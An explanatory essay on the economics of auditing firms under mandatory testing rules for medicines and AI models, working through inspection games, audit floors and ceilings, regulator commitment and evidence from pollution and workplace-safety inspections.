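# Bargaining over audit intensity when firms must test their products

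## Testing rules, audits and what accepting a rule means

A mandatory testing rule legally requires firms to test a product, usually before its release, and to keep or report the results. Medicines are the best-known case, and governments have begun to write similar rules for advanced AI models. Such a rule does not settle how closely the regulator will check that firms did the tests and reported them truthfully. This check is an audit, and either the regulator or an outside body it recognises can carry it out.

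A firm may object to the audits much more than to the tests. It might run many of the tests anyway for its own purposes, but an audit takes staff time, can delay a release and exposes trade secrets to outsiders. So the firm may fight the whole rule to avoid the audits. The regulator can try to win the firm over by promising to audit less, but the audits are also the reason to believe the test results. Whether such a promise can work, and how far the regulator can reduce auditing before the rule has no effect, are questions for the economics of enforcement and bargaining.

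### Testing, disclosure, auditing and approval

In the United States, a firm with a new drug tests it on animals and then, in phases, on people, and sends the data to the medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Running the trials is testing, and handing over the results is disclosure. A disclosure rule determines who must receive the results of tests or audits, such as the regulator alone or the public as well. In an audit, inspectors visit a hospital that took part in the trials and compare its records with what the firm submitted. Alfaro (2024), in training slides for the doctors who run trials, describes the FDA's programme as on-site inspections and data audits meant to protect participants and verify the quality and integrity of the data. Approval is a further step, in which the FDA decides from those data whether the firm may sell the drug.

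Testing rules, audits and vetoes are distinct, and a state can have some without the others, though people often conflate them. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto: the regulator uses the test data to decide whether the firm may go ahead. They point out that a law can require testing, audits or disclosure without a veto. For example, Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order on AI, required developers of certain models to report test results to the government but did not make release depend on the government's consent.

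The FDA's veto keeps bad drugs off the market, and it also gives drug companies good reason to stay in the regulator's favour, because they will need approval for their next drugs and new drugs earn more than old ones. The FDA has less leverage after it approves a drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of the follow-up studies that firms had committed to do on drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the firms had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments, though some of the remaining studies may just have been slow. A testing rule that doesn't lead to an approval decision looks more like those follow-up studies than like the original trials, so it has to rely more on audits.

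### What audit intensity consists of

In economists' models, audit intensity is a single number, the probability *a* that the regulator audits a given release. Real audits also differ in how long they last, how deep they go and how much of the firm's work they cover.

Frequency is the easiest part of audit intensity to count. *FDA BIMO inspection trends*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the FDA classified 1,076 inspections of medical and related research in fiscal year 2024, up from around 650 three years earlier. Coverage is still thin. The FDA has fewer than 100 investigators for thousands of trial sites, so many sites will go a year or more without a visit from one.

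An audit can be as short as a single request for documents or close to permanent supervision. A December 2022 law gave the FDA new authority to request a trial site's records before an inspection or instead of one. At the other extreme, Carpenter and Ezell note that American regulators see hundreds if not thousands of indicators on each large bank every quarter, and that government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

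Depth means how much the auditor gets to see. An auditor of a drug can read only the submitted file, or go deeper and check the original records on site. Even reading the file takes a lot of work. An older workshop report from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, found that reviewers often spent half or more of their time on whether the data were valid. For an AI model the range is wider. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an auditor who can only ask the model questions and read its answers from one who can also examine its inner workings or the records of how the developer built it.

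Scope is the range of activities open to inspection. Of the FDA's inspections in 2024, 609 covered the doctors who ran trials, 99 the sponsoring companies and their contractors, and 86 the ethics boards that oversee trials. A firm could accept frequent audits of one department but oppose a single audit of the whole company.

The frequency and thoroughness of audits can't simply be added together, because firms respond to them differently. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), a survey of research on enforcement, describes a model in which a factory can spend money on being hard to inspect. More frequent inspections make that spending more attractive, while more thorough ones make it less attractive, because the model assumes that thoroughness makes the spending less effective. Heyes concludes that the regulator should inspect less often and more thoroughly than older theory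 advised. An audit cap is a limit on audit intensity that the regulator promises to keep. If it limits only the number of audits, the regulator could still make each remaining audit far more burdensome.

### Why require tests at all

A state could leave testing to the firms and make them pay for whatever harm their products do. Economists call a charge equal to the harm that falls on others a Pigouvian tax, and full liability for damages works in much the same way. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compares this approach with compulsory testing in a two-period model. One developer sells an algorithm to some or all of *N* households. Each additional user harms every household by an amount that nobody knows at the outset. The developer may release the algorithm to everyone at once or begin with a beta test on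 a small group, which may reveal how bad the harm is. A larger group makes this more likely. Without regulation, the developer weighs its revenue against only the part of the harm that it suffers itself, so it releases some products that do more harm than good across all *N* households.

Billing the developer for the actual damage would solve this problem if the developer and society agreed about the risk. In the model, however, the developer is sincerely more optimistic than society, and the regulator cannot see by how much. If society expects damage of 100 and the developer expects 10, a bill that falls due after the event deters the developer as if it were 10. The regulator could instead charge in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm plus a correction for the developer's optimism, but then every developer would gain by pretending to be pessimistic.

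Staged testing avoids this difficulty. When the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator limits the number of users in the first period. After seeing the results, it either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. Every developer in the model is at least as keen to release as the regulator is, so each one releases to as many users as the limit allows, and the regulator doesn't need to find out how optimistic each one is. This achieves the best attainable outcome, judged by society's beliefs about the risk rather than the developer's.

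Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that liability performs well where developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is limited and courts can make firms pay for damage. Their ranking of policies has also changed with the model. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough alone, and that testing combined with liability came close to the optimum when tests were cheap. The model therefore makes a respectable case for a testing duty only under particular conditions. It also leaves out auditing, because it assumes that everybody observes the results of the beta test and that developers cannot skip the test or falsify the results. Since real developers can do both, the advantage of testing over taxes depends on somebody checking.

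### Accepting and refusing a rule

A regulator has reason to care whether firms accept a legal duty, because firms can resist or avoid it. Before a legislature enacts the duty, they can lobby to block or weaken it. Afterwards they can sue. Heyes repeats a remark by William Reilly, a former head of the American Environmental Protection Agency, that opponents contested four out of every five of his decisions in court. That is one official's impression, not a statistic, but it gives an idea of what a regulator may face. A firm can also keep the product off the market where the rule applies, or move the work to another country.

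A firm can refuse a rule without openly rejecting it by complying only on paper. Heyes describes factories that set up "sanitized areas", clean but useless parts of a plant meant to ensure that an inspector sampling the site will probably find nothing wrong. Official figures can miss much of this evasion. Heyes cites a 1979 US government report which estimated that only 3 per cent of the sources officially listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were.

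Harsher penalties, the obvious response, have limits. Statutes often cap fines, and courts and politicians resist ruinous ones. A firm can't pay more than it owns, and some large companies put their riskiest work into subsidiaries that own very little. In some of the models Heyes surveys, a bigger fine leads firms to spend more on contesting it, and compliance may even get worse.

A firm accepts a rule when it chooses to support it or comply with it, though it could have lobbied, sued, withheld the product or left. The firm's refusal loss, *R*, is what it expects to lose by refusing, including legal bills, forgone sales and the cost of moving. *R* is large for a firm that cannot do without the market. The regulator's fallback, *D*, is what it can still achieve without an agreement, perhaps through existing liability law. If the two sides negotiate, a bargaining weight, *β*, between 0 and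 1 measures how far the outcome favours the firm.

### A numerical example

Take one firm with one product to release. All amounts are in millions, and an audit always discovers whether the firm did the tests.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | Cost to the firm of testing honestly | 2 |
| *F* | Penalty if an audit finds that the firm skipped the tests | 20 |
| *m* | Cost of an audit to the regulator | 1 |
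| *k* | Burden of an audit on the firm, even an honest one | 10 |
| *H* | Harm from skipped tests that go undetected | 8 |
| *R* | Refusal loss: what refusing the rule costs the firm | 6 |
| *w* | Value to the regulator of what it learns from an audit | 11 |

The numbers are illustrative and don't describe an actual industry. An audit costs this firm five times as much as the tests, which reflects the complaint that sets off the problem.

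The firm and the regulator are playing a game in the economist's sense, meaning that how each fares depends on both players' choices. A player's best response is the choice that serves it best given what the other does. If the firm expects no audit, its best response is to skip the tests and save 2. If it has accepted the rule and expects an audit with certainty, its best response is to test, because testing costs 2 while skipping the tests brings a penalty of 20, and the audit burdens it by 10 either way. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing its choice alone.

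An equilibrium can be bad for both the regulator and the firm. Once the firm has accepted the rule, each audit costs the regulator 1 and gives it information worth 11, so the regulator's best response is to audit every release. Honest testing then costs the firm 2 + 10 = 12. The firm expects this and refuses the rule, since refusal costs only 6. The regulator gets neither the tests nor the audits, although the firm might have accepted a smaller chance of an audit.

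The regulator here lacks commitment, the power to bind itself in advance to something it may later wish not to do. It didn't need this power in the model of staged testing, because once the test results were in, it wanted to do what the plan prescribed. With audits, what it wants changes after the firm has agreed. Announcing a policy doesn't solve this problem. In December 2025 the FDA published guidance on how it conducts its research inspections, as the 2022 law required. IPN's *FDA guidance (Dec 2025)*, a summary for makers of medical devices, notes that the document is nonbinding, so firms can learn from it what to expect but get no guarantee.

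The regulator may also be tempted to audit too little. If *w* is zero, it learns nothing useful from auditing an honest firm. Once it trusts the firm to test, each audit costs 1 and brings no benefit, so a regulator short of inspectors will stop auditing. A firm that foresees this skips the tests, and the public bears the harm of 8. The regulator therefore has to make two promises that the firm believes. It must promise to audit at least at the audit floor, the lowest intensity at which the firm does better by testing honestly, and no higher than the audit ceiling, the highest intensity at which the firm still prefers the rule to refusing it.

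## The least auditing that keeps firms honest

To find the audit floor, compare what a firm expects to pay if it tests with what it expects to pay if it doesn't. Suppose it has accepted the rule and believes that the regulator will audit its release with probability *a*. Honest testing costs it *c*, plus an expected *ak* for the disruption of an audit. Skipping the tests saves *c* but exposes the firm to an expected penalty of *aF*, and the expected disruption is the same. The firm does at least as well by testing when

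*c* + *ak* ≤ *aF* + *ak*, which simplifies to *a* ≥ *c*/*F*.

In the example, *c* is 2 and *F* is 20, so the audit floor is 0.1. The regulator has to audit one release in ten, at random.

The burden *k* cancels because honest and dishonest firms both bear it. It strongly affects whether a firm accepts the rule, but not whether the firm tests after accepting. A regulator can therefore make audits less disruptive without weakening deterrence, as long as the audits remain as revealing.

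The two burdens cancel only if they are equal. A firm with no test records might get through its audit quickly, since there is little to read. If its burden were 5 while an honest firm's was 10, the floor would rise to 2/(20 − 5), or about 0.13. If discovering the skipped tests instead led to a long investigation that raised its burden to 15, the floor would fall to 2/(20 + 5), or 0.08. The floor would also rise if audits sometimes missed skipped tests.

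The penalty matters as much as the cost of the tests. Doubling *F* to 40 halves the floor, and a statute that caps the fine at 4 raises it to one release in two. *F* also depends on more than the statute. *Incomplete enforcement with endogenous regulatory choice* (Garvie and Keeler, 1994) models a pollution regulator that must spend money to measure a firm's emissions and then to build the case for a fine. The size of the fine depends on how much the regulator spends on the case and how far the courts support it. In the model, expensive monitoring and strong sanctions lead to few checks and vigorous prosecution, while cheap monitoring and weak powers lead to frequent contact and some tolerance of violations. The same audit cap could therefore be ample in one country and far too low in another. If the regulator in the example expected to collect only half of the nominal penalty, it would need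 to audit twice as often.

Firms also differ in *c*. A developer whose tests cost 5 has a floor of 0.25, so a single industry-wide limit has to be high enough to permit the auditing needed to deter the firm with the most to gain from skipping tests.

### The inspection game without commitment

The floor is based on how a firm responds to a given audit intensity, but the regulator may not choose that intensity. To see whether it will, suppose again that *w* is zero, and that the penalty is a transfer from the firm to the state that the regulator doesn't count as a gain. The firm decides whether to test and the regulator decides whether to audit, each without seeing the other's choice.

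| | Regulator audits | Regulator does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | Firm pays 12, regulator loses 1 | Firm pays 2, regulator loses 0 |
| Firm skips the tests | Firm pays 30, regulator loses 1 | Firm pays 0, regulator loses 8 |

The firm wants to test only if the regulator will audit, and the regulator wants to audit only if the firm has skipped the tests. Whatever definite choices they make, one of them would rather switch, so no such pair of choices is an equilibrium.

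The equilibrium is instead in mixed strategies, with each side randomising at the rate that leaves the other indifferent. If the firm skips the tests with probability *s*, the regulator's expected loss is 8*s* if it doesn't audit and 1 if it does, so the two are equal when *s* = *m*/*H* = 1/8. The regulator audits at the floor of 0.1, where the firm is indifferent. The regulator's expected loss is 1, no better than if it audited every release. The firm's expected cost is 3, made up of 2 for the tests and 1 for the expected burden of an audit.

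Raising the penalty does not change how often the firm cheats in this game. With *F* at 40, the regulator audits half as often, but the firm still skips the tests one time in eight because that rate depends only on the regulator's costs, *m* and *H*. This result arises partly because the model gives the firm a yes-or-no choice. Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, let the offender choose how serious the violation is and assume that each extra bit of detection costs the enforcer more than the last. In their version of the simultaneous game, a heavier sanction reduces both violations and enforcement.

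Economists have found the same leftover cheating in settings that look different. *The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) models a tax authority that makes no promise to audit and decides only after seeing the returns. Some taxpayers are honest out of habit. The others sometimes report a low income when they have a high one, just often enough to make auditing low reports worth the cost. *Auditing without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) models a principal who hires an agent who knows more about the cost of the work. A principal who cannot promise to audit must accept some misreporting, because there would be no reason to audit an agent who never lied. The contract may also require more output than would be efficient if both knew the costs.

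### What the regulator gains by binding itself

Now suppose the regulator announces a binding audit rate of *a* = 0.1 before the firm decides. The firm is indifferent between testing and skipping, and it tests. The regulator's loss falls from 1 to 0.1, the cost of auditing one release in ten. The firm's expected cost is still 3, so the regulator gains without making the firm worse off. The audit rate is also the same as before, so an outsider who only counted audits could not tell whether the regulator had committed to it.

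von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves this in general for games of this shape, building on earlier work by the mathematician Michael Maschler. The usual name for the arrangement is inspector leadership: the inspector commits to a probability of inspection, and the other side learns it and then responds. An inspector who leads chooses the same probability as one who doesn't, gains from doing so, and leaves the other side exactly as well off.

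At an audit rate of exactly 0.1, the firm does equally well whether or not it tests, but in equilibrium it must test. If it skipped the tests at that rate, the regulator would want to commit to a slightly higher one, 0.1 + ε, at which testing is strictly better for the firm. But the regulator would always prefer an even smaller ε, so it would have no best choice and there would be no equilibrium.

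A real regulator would add a margin above the floor. Raising audit intensity from 0.10 to 0.11 adds only 0.01 per release in audit costs. But at 0.09, the firm skips the tests every time, and the regulator loses 0.09 in audit costs plus 0.91 × 8 in undetected harm, or 7.37 in total. A regulator never knows a firm's testing costs or the penalty it will actually recover to within a few per cent, so capping audits at its best estimate of the floor is risky.

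The form of the cap matters too. The main model in von Stengel's paper has a fixed number of periods and a smaller number of inspections, which the inspected party can count. Under inspector leadership, the inspected party obeys the law while any inspections remain. Once they run out, it violates in every remaining period, up to its intended number of violations. With three periods, one inspection and a penalty equal to the gain from one violation, the inspector uses the inspection in the first period with probability 1/4, in the second with probability 1/4 and in the third with probability 1/2. So half the time, the inspected party has one or two periods left in which it can violate without being inspected.

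If a firm is promised "no more than one audit a year", an audit halfway through the year leaves it undeterred for the rest. Giving each release a 10 per cent chance of being audited avoids this problem. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could similarly set an overall frequency of inspections and use a public randomising device, instead of fixing their number. The disadvantage for the firm is that it can't know how many audits it will face. Over ten releases it can expect one on average, but there is about a 7 per cent chance of three or more, so asking for a guaranteed maximum is reasonable from its own point of view.

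### Why the promise to keep auditing is hard to keep

If the promise works, the regulator comes to trust the firm and is tempted to stop auditing. Von Stengel notes the same temptation for any inspector who cannot commit. Budgets add to the pressure, because after a long run of clean audits, a treasury may well conclude that the money would do more good elsewhere.

Many models of enforcement assume that the government can commit to an audit rate. Garvie and Keeler justify this assumption in a footnote, arguing that governments can tax, legislate and coerce, so it is sensible to think of them as able to commit relative to private firms. This argument has some force, because an audit rate fixed by statute is harder to abandon than one announced in a press release, but the legislature can still repeal the statute.

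Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, starts from the opposite assumption, that a government cannot legally bind its future self and that firms know this. His main case is fuel economy standards for American cars. In 1975 Congress set standards for model years from 1978 onwards, which gave manufacturers time to redesign their vehicles. In 1984 and 1985 the manufacturers asked for relief, which the government granted only as the model years in question began. By then it was too late to redesign anything, and firms could have met the standard only by restricting which cars they sold. A threat this expensive to carry out is hard to believe, and simple theory predicts that firms will ignore it and invest nothing. Yet in the 1970s car makers installed costly pollution controls that they had loudly opposed.

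Kleit explains this by splitting the government in two. A bureau always prefers to enforce the standard, because it answers to the legislative committee that fought for the standard and controls the bureau's budget. The executive cares about the whole country and would grant relief if firms hadn't prepared, but firms are unsure whether it is strong enough to overrule the bureau. A firm makes no early investment if it is certain that relief will come, and invests the socially best amount if it is certain that relief won't. A firm that is unsure still invests much of that amount. For example, when late compliance costs twice as much as the same amount of early compliance, a firm that thinks relief is as likely as not makes three quarters of the best investment. A strong executive may refuse relief that it would like to grant, so that firms keep doubting its strength.

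The lesson for audits is that the decision should rest with a body that wants to carry them out, not with a minister who will be asked each year whether they are still necessary. Such a body would keep auditing honest firms long after a cost-conscious regulator had stopped. But firms will also suspect it of auditing too much, so they will find a promise to respect the audit ceiling harder to believe.

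A regulator can also break its promise because it lacks the capacity to keep it. Lukyanov's working paper *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2026, first version 2025) studies a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector has the capacity to audit. A constrained inspector audits at a fixed low rate, while a functioning one chooses its effort and audits more often even when that effort is low. Each period without an audit therefore makes the firm think it more likely that the inspector is constrained. After enough periods without an audit, every firm that is free to choose violates the rule, even though a functioning inspector would by then be making its maximum effort.

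A simplified calculation with the floor of 0.1 shows the mechanism. Suppose a firm thinks it equally likely that the regulator can audit 20 per cent of releases or only 2 per cent. It expects an audit with probability 0.11, just above the floor, so it tests. Its estimate falls to 0.101 after one release without an audit and to 0.092 after two, so it skips the tests on the third. A single audit at that point would raise the estimate to about 0.18, and it would then take eleven more releases without an audit to bring it below the floor again. This firm looks only one release ahead. Lukyanov's firms also weigh the future income they would lose if an audit exposed them, and for patient firms the run without audits that is sure to produce violations can be very long. He claims only that firms will violate if such a run occurs, not that one must occur.

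Deterrence depends on what the firm can observe. An audit that finds nothing wrong still shows that the inspector can audit, so a regulator that publishes only its enforcement actions loses the deterrent value of its clean audits. Lukyanov also finds that narrowing the gap between the two kinds of inspector helps. If the rates were 17 and 5 per cent instead of 20 and 2, the firm would begin with the same estimate of 0.11 but stay honest for one release longer.

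The model also gives a reason to set the audit cap well above the floor. Suppose the regulator promises never to audit at a rate above the floor of 0.1. If a firm sees even a small chance that the regulator will audit less than that, it expects an average rate below 0.1 and skips the tests from the beginning.

### Paying auditors to stay alert

Paying auditors a bounty for each violation they find can reduce cheating but can't eliminate it, because auditors who depend on bounties have no reason to audit if firms never cheat. In the inspection game, the firm skips the tests just often enough to make an audit worth its cost. If a bounty raised the auditor's gain from finding a violation from 8 to 20, the firm would skip the tests one time in twenty instead of one in eight.

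Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, are more critical of bounties, based on a model of private auditors and AI companies. An auditor can invest in good methods, which detect unsafe development 60 per cent of the time, or save the money and detect nothing. Investing lowers the auditor's payoff by 1. Companies see which kind of auditor they face before they decide how safely to work. In the simulations, 50 auditors and 50 companies tend over time to copy their most successful peers.

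Under a bounty, an auditor who invests in quality deters the companies from behaving unsafely, so it has no violations to catch. It spends 1 and earns nothing, while an auditor who doesn't invest loses nothing. Auditors therefore learn not to invest, and the companies go back to behaving unsafely wherever only a good auditor would have deterred them. Larger bounties don't help, because the auditor is still paid only for catching violations that its investment prevents.

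The scheme that works in the model, which Bova et al. call vigilant incentives, reverses the bounty. The government pays every auditor a fee for each company it oversees and takes the fee back if it later finds that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. The fee only has to exceed the cost of the auditor's investment. With a fee of 1.2, an auditor that invests keeps 0.2 after costs. If it doesn't invest, companies exploit its inability to detect unsafe behaviour, and it loses the fee when the government eventually finds out.

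This depends heavily on the government finding out. Bova et al. accept that it would have to monitor AI incidents closely, and the harm from a skipped test may take years to surface or may never be traced to it. Even in the simulations some auditors remain low-quality, and the scheme can slow companies down where the risks are too low to justify it. Still, a standing fee fits well with a low audit intensity, because the auditor's income doesn't depend on how many audits it carries out or what they find, whereas a cap on audits would deprive auditors who rely on bounties of income.

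### Fixed rates or targeted audits

A regulator that commits to a published audit rate gives up the freedom to focus on where it suspects violations. Leshem and Tabbach study the value of this freedom. In their model, the enforcer can either commit in advance to a uniform level of investigation or wait to see how serious a violation is before deciding how hard to pursue it. An oil spill is a typical case, because anyone can see that it happened and roughly how large it is. Investigation recovers some of the harm, so the enforcer has a reason to pursue offenders even without committing in advance.

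Neither commitment nor waiting is always better for the enforcer. In one numerical example, an enforcer that commits detects 58 per cent of offences and reduces the level of violation to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. An enforcer that waits detects only 30 per cent, but the level of violation is barely higher, at 0.49, because the offender holds back to avoid provoking it. The total loss from harm and enforcement costs is 0.4 with waiting and 0.5 with commitment. Waiting tends to be better when sanctions are weak. Commitment is better when the cost of enforcement rises linearly with its intensity, as it does in the example of the firm and its tests.

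Commitment is also preferable for audits of testing for a more basic reason. Flexibility in Leshem and Tabbach's sense requires a violation that the enforcer can see, and skipped tests usually stay hidden until the product causes harm. The case then looks much more like the oil spill. This suggests that an audit cap should cover only routine audits, leaving the regulator free to investigate after an incident.

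An experiment with pollution inspectors in the Indian state of Gujarat gives some idea of how much discretion can matter. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by a research network that specialises in field trials, reports that researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and randomly assigned 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants to receive more inspections. Each of the 481 was to get one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each of the next three, or about three visits a year. The inspectors had no say in which of these plants received the extra visits. The treatment more than doubled the number of inspections relative to the other 479 plants.

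*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that plants with extra inspections complied only slightly more. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits that inspectors chose. The researchers fitted a model of the regulator's behaviour to the data to separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of less choice over which plants to visit. They estimate that half of the plants would normally receive less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may receive ten. In their simulations, targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure comes from the fitted model, not directly from the experiment, but it is consistent with the weak effect of the random visits. The size of the difference is striking because, by the researchers' own account,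 the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting.

A limit on visits to any one firm would have weakened this system where it was most useful. A ceiling of three a year, for instance, would not have affected most plants but would have spared the dirtiest up to seven visits. A limit on the average number of inspections across an industry would not have had this effect, but an individual firm gains little from such a limit because it could still receive ten visits.

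Random inspections can make workplaces safer. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, studied California's workplace safety agency, which chose some workplaces in hazardous industries for inspection by lottery. They compared 409 workplaces that received a random inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. They found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or made firms more likely to fail.

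The two studies are compatible because they measure different effects. The Californian one estimates the effect of an inspection on the workplace inspected, and the Indian one estimates the effect of adding random inspections to a regulator's targeted ones. California's agency also combined targeting with random selection, using its judgement to choose industries and a lottery to choose workplaces within them. A regulator of product testing could do the same and publish a separate audit rate for each class of risk. Firms would then know their odds of being audited, and the regulator would keep some freedom to concentrate on dangerous products. The Californian evidence on jobs and sales also suggests that firms may overstate the burden of inspections, although product audits could delay a launch or expose trade secrets, which safety inspections don't.

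Telling firms how often they will be audited is very different from telling them the dates. Under American air pollution law, many monitors recorded particle pollution only once every six days, on dates that the federal government announced in advance. Using satellite measurements, Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found that pollution in the monitored areas was about 1.6 per cent higher on the days without monitoring. The gap was wider when pollution was high and a city was at risk of breaking the federal standard, and cities issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to lower the readings.

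An average gap of 1.6 per cent is small, but a city cannot turn most of its traffic and industry on and off to suit a calendar. A firm can easily choose which releases to test. Suppose the regulator in the example audited exactly every tenth release and the firm knew which one. Average audit intensity would still be 0.1, but the firm would test only the tenth release. Over ten releases the regulator would lose 73, made up of 72 from nine harms of 8 each and 1 from the audit. If it chose releases at random at the same average rate, it would lose 1.

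## Promises not to audit too much

A firm that accepts the rule and tests honestly expects to pay *c* + *ak*, while one that refuses expects to lose *R*. Accepting costs no more than refusing when

*c* + *ak* ≤ *R*, which rearranges to *a* ≤ (*R* − *c*)/*k*.

In the example, the audit ceiling is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. The floor was 0.1, so any rate from one release in ten to four in ten is high enough to make the firm test and low enough for it to accept. The two sides' bargaining power determines where in that range they settle.

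The penalty *F* has no effect on the ceiling, because a firm that tests honestly never pays it. It would lower the ceiling if auditors made mistakes. If they wrongly penalised one honest firm in twenty, each audit would cost an honest firm 11 on average instead of 10, and the ceiling would fall to about 0.36.

The firm also accepts audit rates below the floor, and prefers them to higher rates. At a rate of 0.05, it would accept the rule, skip the tests and expect to pay 0.05 × (20 + 10) = 1.5, so wide acceptance of a rule is not evidence that it works.

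### When there is no room for a deal

A deal exists only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling. Setting *c*/*F* ≤ (*R* − *c*)/*k* and rearranging gives

*R* ≥ *c*(1 + *k*/*F*).

The right-hand side is what honest testing costs the firm at the lowest audit rate that deters cheating. In the example, this cost is 3, half of what the firm would lose by refusing, so there is some slack. Changing one number at a time shows how large the slack is.

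| Number that changes | Value in the example | No deal exists if it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing, *c* | 2 | rises above 4 |
| Penalty, *F* | 20 | falls below 5 |
| Burden of an audit, *k* | 10 | rises above 40 |
| Refusal loss, *R* | 6 | falls below 3 |

Changes that are too small to close the range individually can close it together. With tests costing 3, a penalty of 10 and an audit burden of 15, the floor is 0.3 and the ceiling is 0.2. The range also differs between firms. The developer whose tests cost 5 has a floor of 0.25 and a ceiling of 0.1, so it will not both accept the rule and obey it under any audit cap.

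Making audits less disruptive looks like the most attractive way to widen the range. Halving *k* doubles the ceiling to 0.8 without changing the floor. A higher penalty lowers the floor, but courts and legislatures limit penalties. The regulator can also raise *R* by making refusal worse for the firm, which then accepts more auditing but may look for other ways to fight.

### Why a bare promise fails

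Even if the regulator announces a rate inside the range, it still gains a net 10 from each further audit once the firm has accepted. It would therefore audit every release, and a firm that foresees this refuses.

Some formal models also predict too much auditing. Ahmadzadeh (2023), in *Costly state verification with ex post participation constraint*, points out that audits are more likely in Khalil's model, where the principal cannot commit to auditing, than when the principal can commit. The motive is different, since Khalil's principal audits to limit misreporting, not because audits of honest agents are useful.

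The firm fears what economists call the hold-up problem. One party makes an investment that is worth much more inside a relationship than outside it, and the other then imposes worse terms because leaving has become expensive. A firm that accepts a testing rule may build a laboratory, hire testers and plan its launches around the regulator's timetable. Suppose these commitments raise the cost of pulling out from 6 to 15. At the outset, the firm would have refused any audit rate above 0.4, but now it would put up with an audit of every release, at a cost of 12, rather than leave.

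Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, describes a firm in California that took this risk. The firm could change how it made its products and cut hydrocarbon emissions further than the legally required scrubber would, at a much lower cost. But it had to develop the new method without formal approval. It sent the pollution agency letters about its progress, which the agency would discuss only unofficially, by phone. The cooperation worked. If the agency had later insisted on the scrubber as well, the firm's costs would have been about $4 million a year instead of $2 million, by Scholz's rough estimate.

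The ratchet effect is a related danger, in which a regulator uses what it learns from a cooperative firm to demand more. The term comes from planned economies, where a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the next year. Suppose an audit costs the firm 5 but the firm claims it costs 10, and the regulator audits as often as it thinks the firm will tolerate. While the regulator believes the claim, it audits at a rate of 0.4 and the firm's total cost is 4. Once the auditors notice how smoothly the audits go, the regulator raises the rate to 0.8 and the firm's total cost rises to 6. The firm would therefore be willing to spend up to 2 per release to make audits look harder than they are.

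A firm that doubts the regulator's promise will ask for a lower cap. Suppose it thinks the regulator will keep a cap of 0.1 with probability *q* and otherwise audit every release. It then expects an audit rate of 0.1*q* + (1 − *q*), which is at most 0.4 only if *q* is at least two thirds. With a cap of 0.25, *q* has to be at least 0.8, and with a cap of 0.4, the firm has to be certain that the regulator will keep its promise.

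### Keeping the promise for the sake of later releases

A regulator that deals with the same firm for years has more to lose by breaking its word. Suppose the cap is 0.4, the firm can tell whether the regulator has kept to it, and the firm leaves the scheme for good after a breach. By auditing a release for certain, the regulator gets 10 instead of an average of 4, a gain of 6. On every later release it loses the 4 it would have had from audits, and the public bears the harm of 8 from an untested product, which makes 12. The discount factor, δ, is the weight from 0 to 1 that the regulator gives to the next release relative to the present one. The promise holds if

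6 ≤ 12(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 12δ/(1 − δ),

and so if δ is at least 1/3.

For other caps, the gain from a breach is 10(1 − *a*) and the later loss is 8 + 10*a* per release, so the condition becomes δ ≥ 10(1 − *a*)/18. At a cap of 0.1, δ must be at least 1/2. A doubtful firm wants a low cap as insurance, but a lower cap gives the regulator more to gain from breaking it.

A discount factor of at least 1/3 is easy to meet for a regulator that expects frequent releases, but harder when releases are rare and the officials who decide on audits may soon leave. Scholz defines the discount factor as ordinary time preference multiplied by the chance that there will be another round. Suppose an official values next year's results at 0.9 of this year's and has an 80 per cent chance of still being in the job by then. Her discount factor is 0.72 for one year, about 0.37 for three years and 0.27 for four. A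 firm could just about rely on her to respect the 0.4 cap if it releases a product every three years, but not if it releases one every four.

The threat to leave for good is also harsher than most firms would want to carry out. If the firm stayed away for only one release, the regulator would gain 6 now and lose 12 on the next release, so δ would have to be at least 1/2.

Scholz studies this kind of limited retaliation from the agency's side. He treats enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where both sides do better by cooperating than by fighting, but each does better still by exploiting the other's cooperation. In his pollution example, the firm pays $2 million a year if both cooperate and $3 million if they fight. It pays $1 million if it cheats a lenient agency and $4 million if it cooperates while the agency enforces every rule. The agency plays tit for tat, enforcing strictly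 against any firm that evaded the rules in the last round and treating the rest leniently. Against this strategy, a firm does best to comply if its discount factor is above 0.5. Scholz puts the average industrial company's discount factor at about 0.8, so most firms should cooperate out of self-interest alone.

He also finds that closer supervision can undermine cooperation. In another of his examples, firms cooperate if their discount factor is above 0.67. When the agency gets better at monitoring cooperative firms, but no better at monitoring evasive ones, the threshold rises to 0.92. Freedom from close supervision was part of the firms' reward for cooperating, so some of them now do better by evading. This is another form of the audit ceiling, except that too much monitoring leads firms to evade rather than openly refuse.

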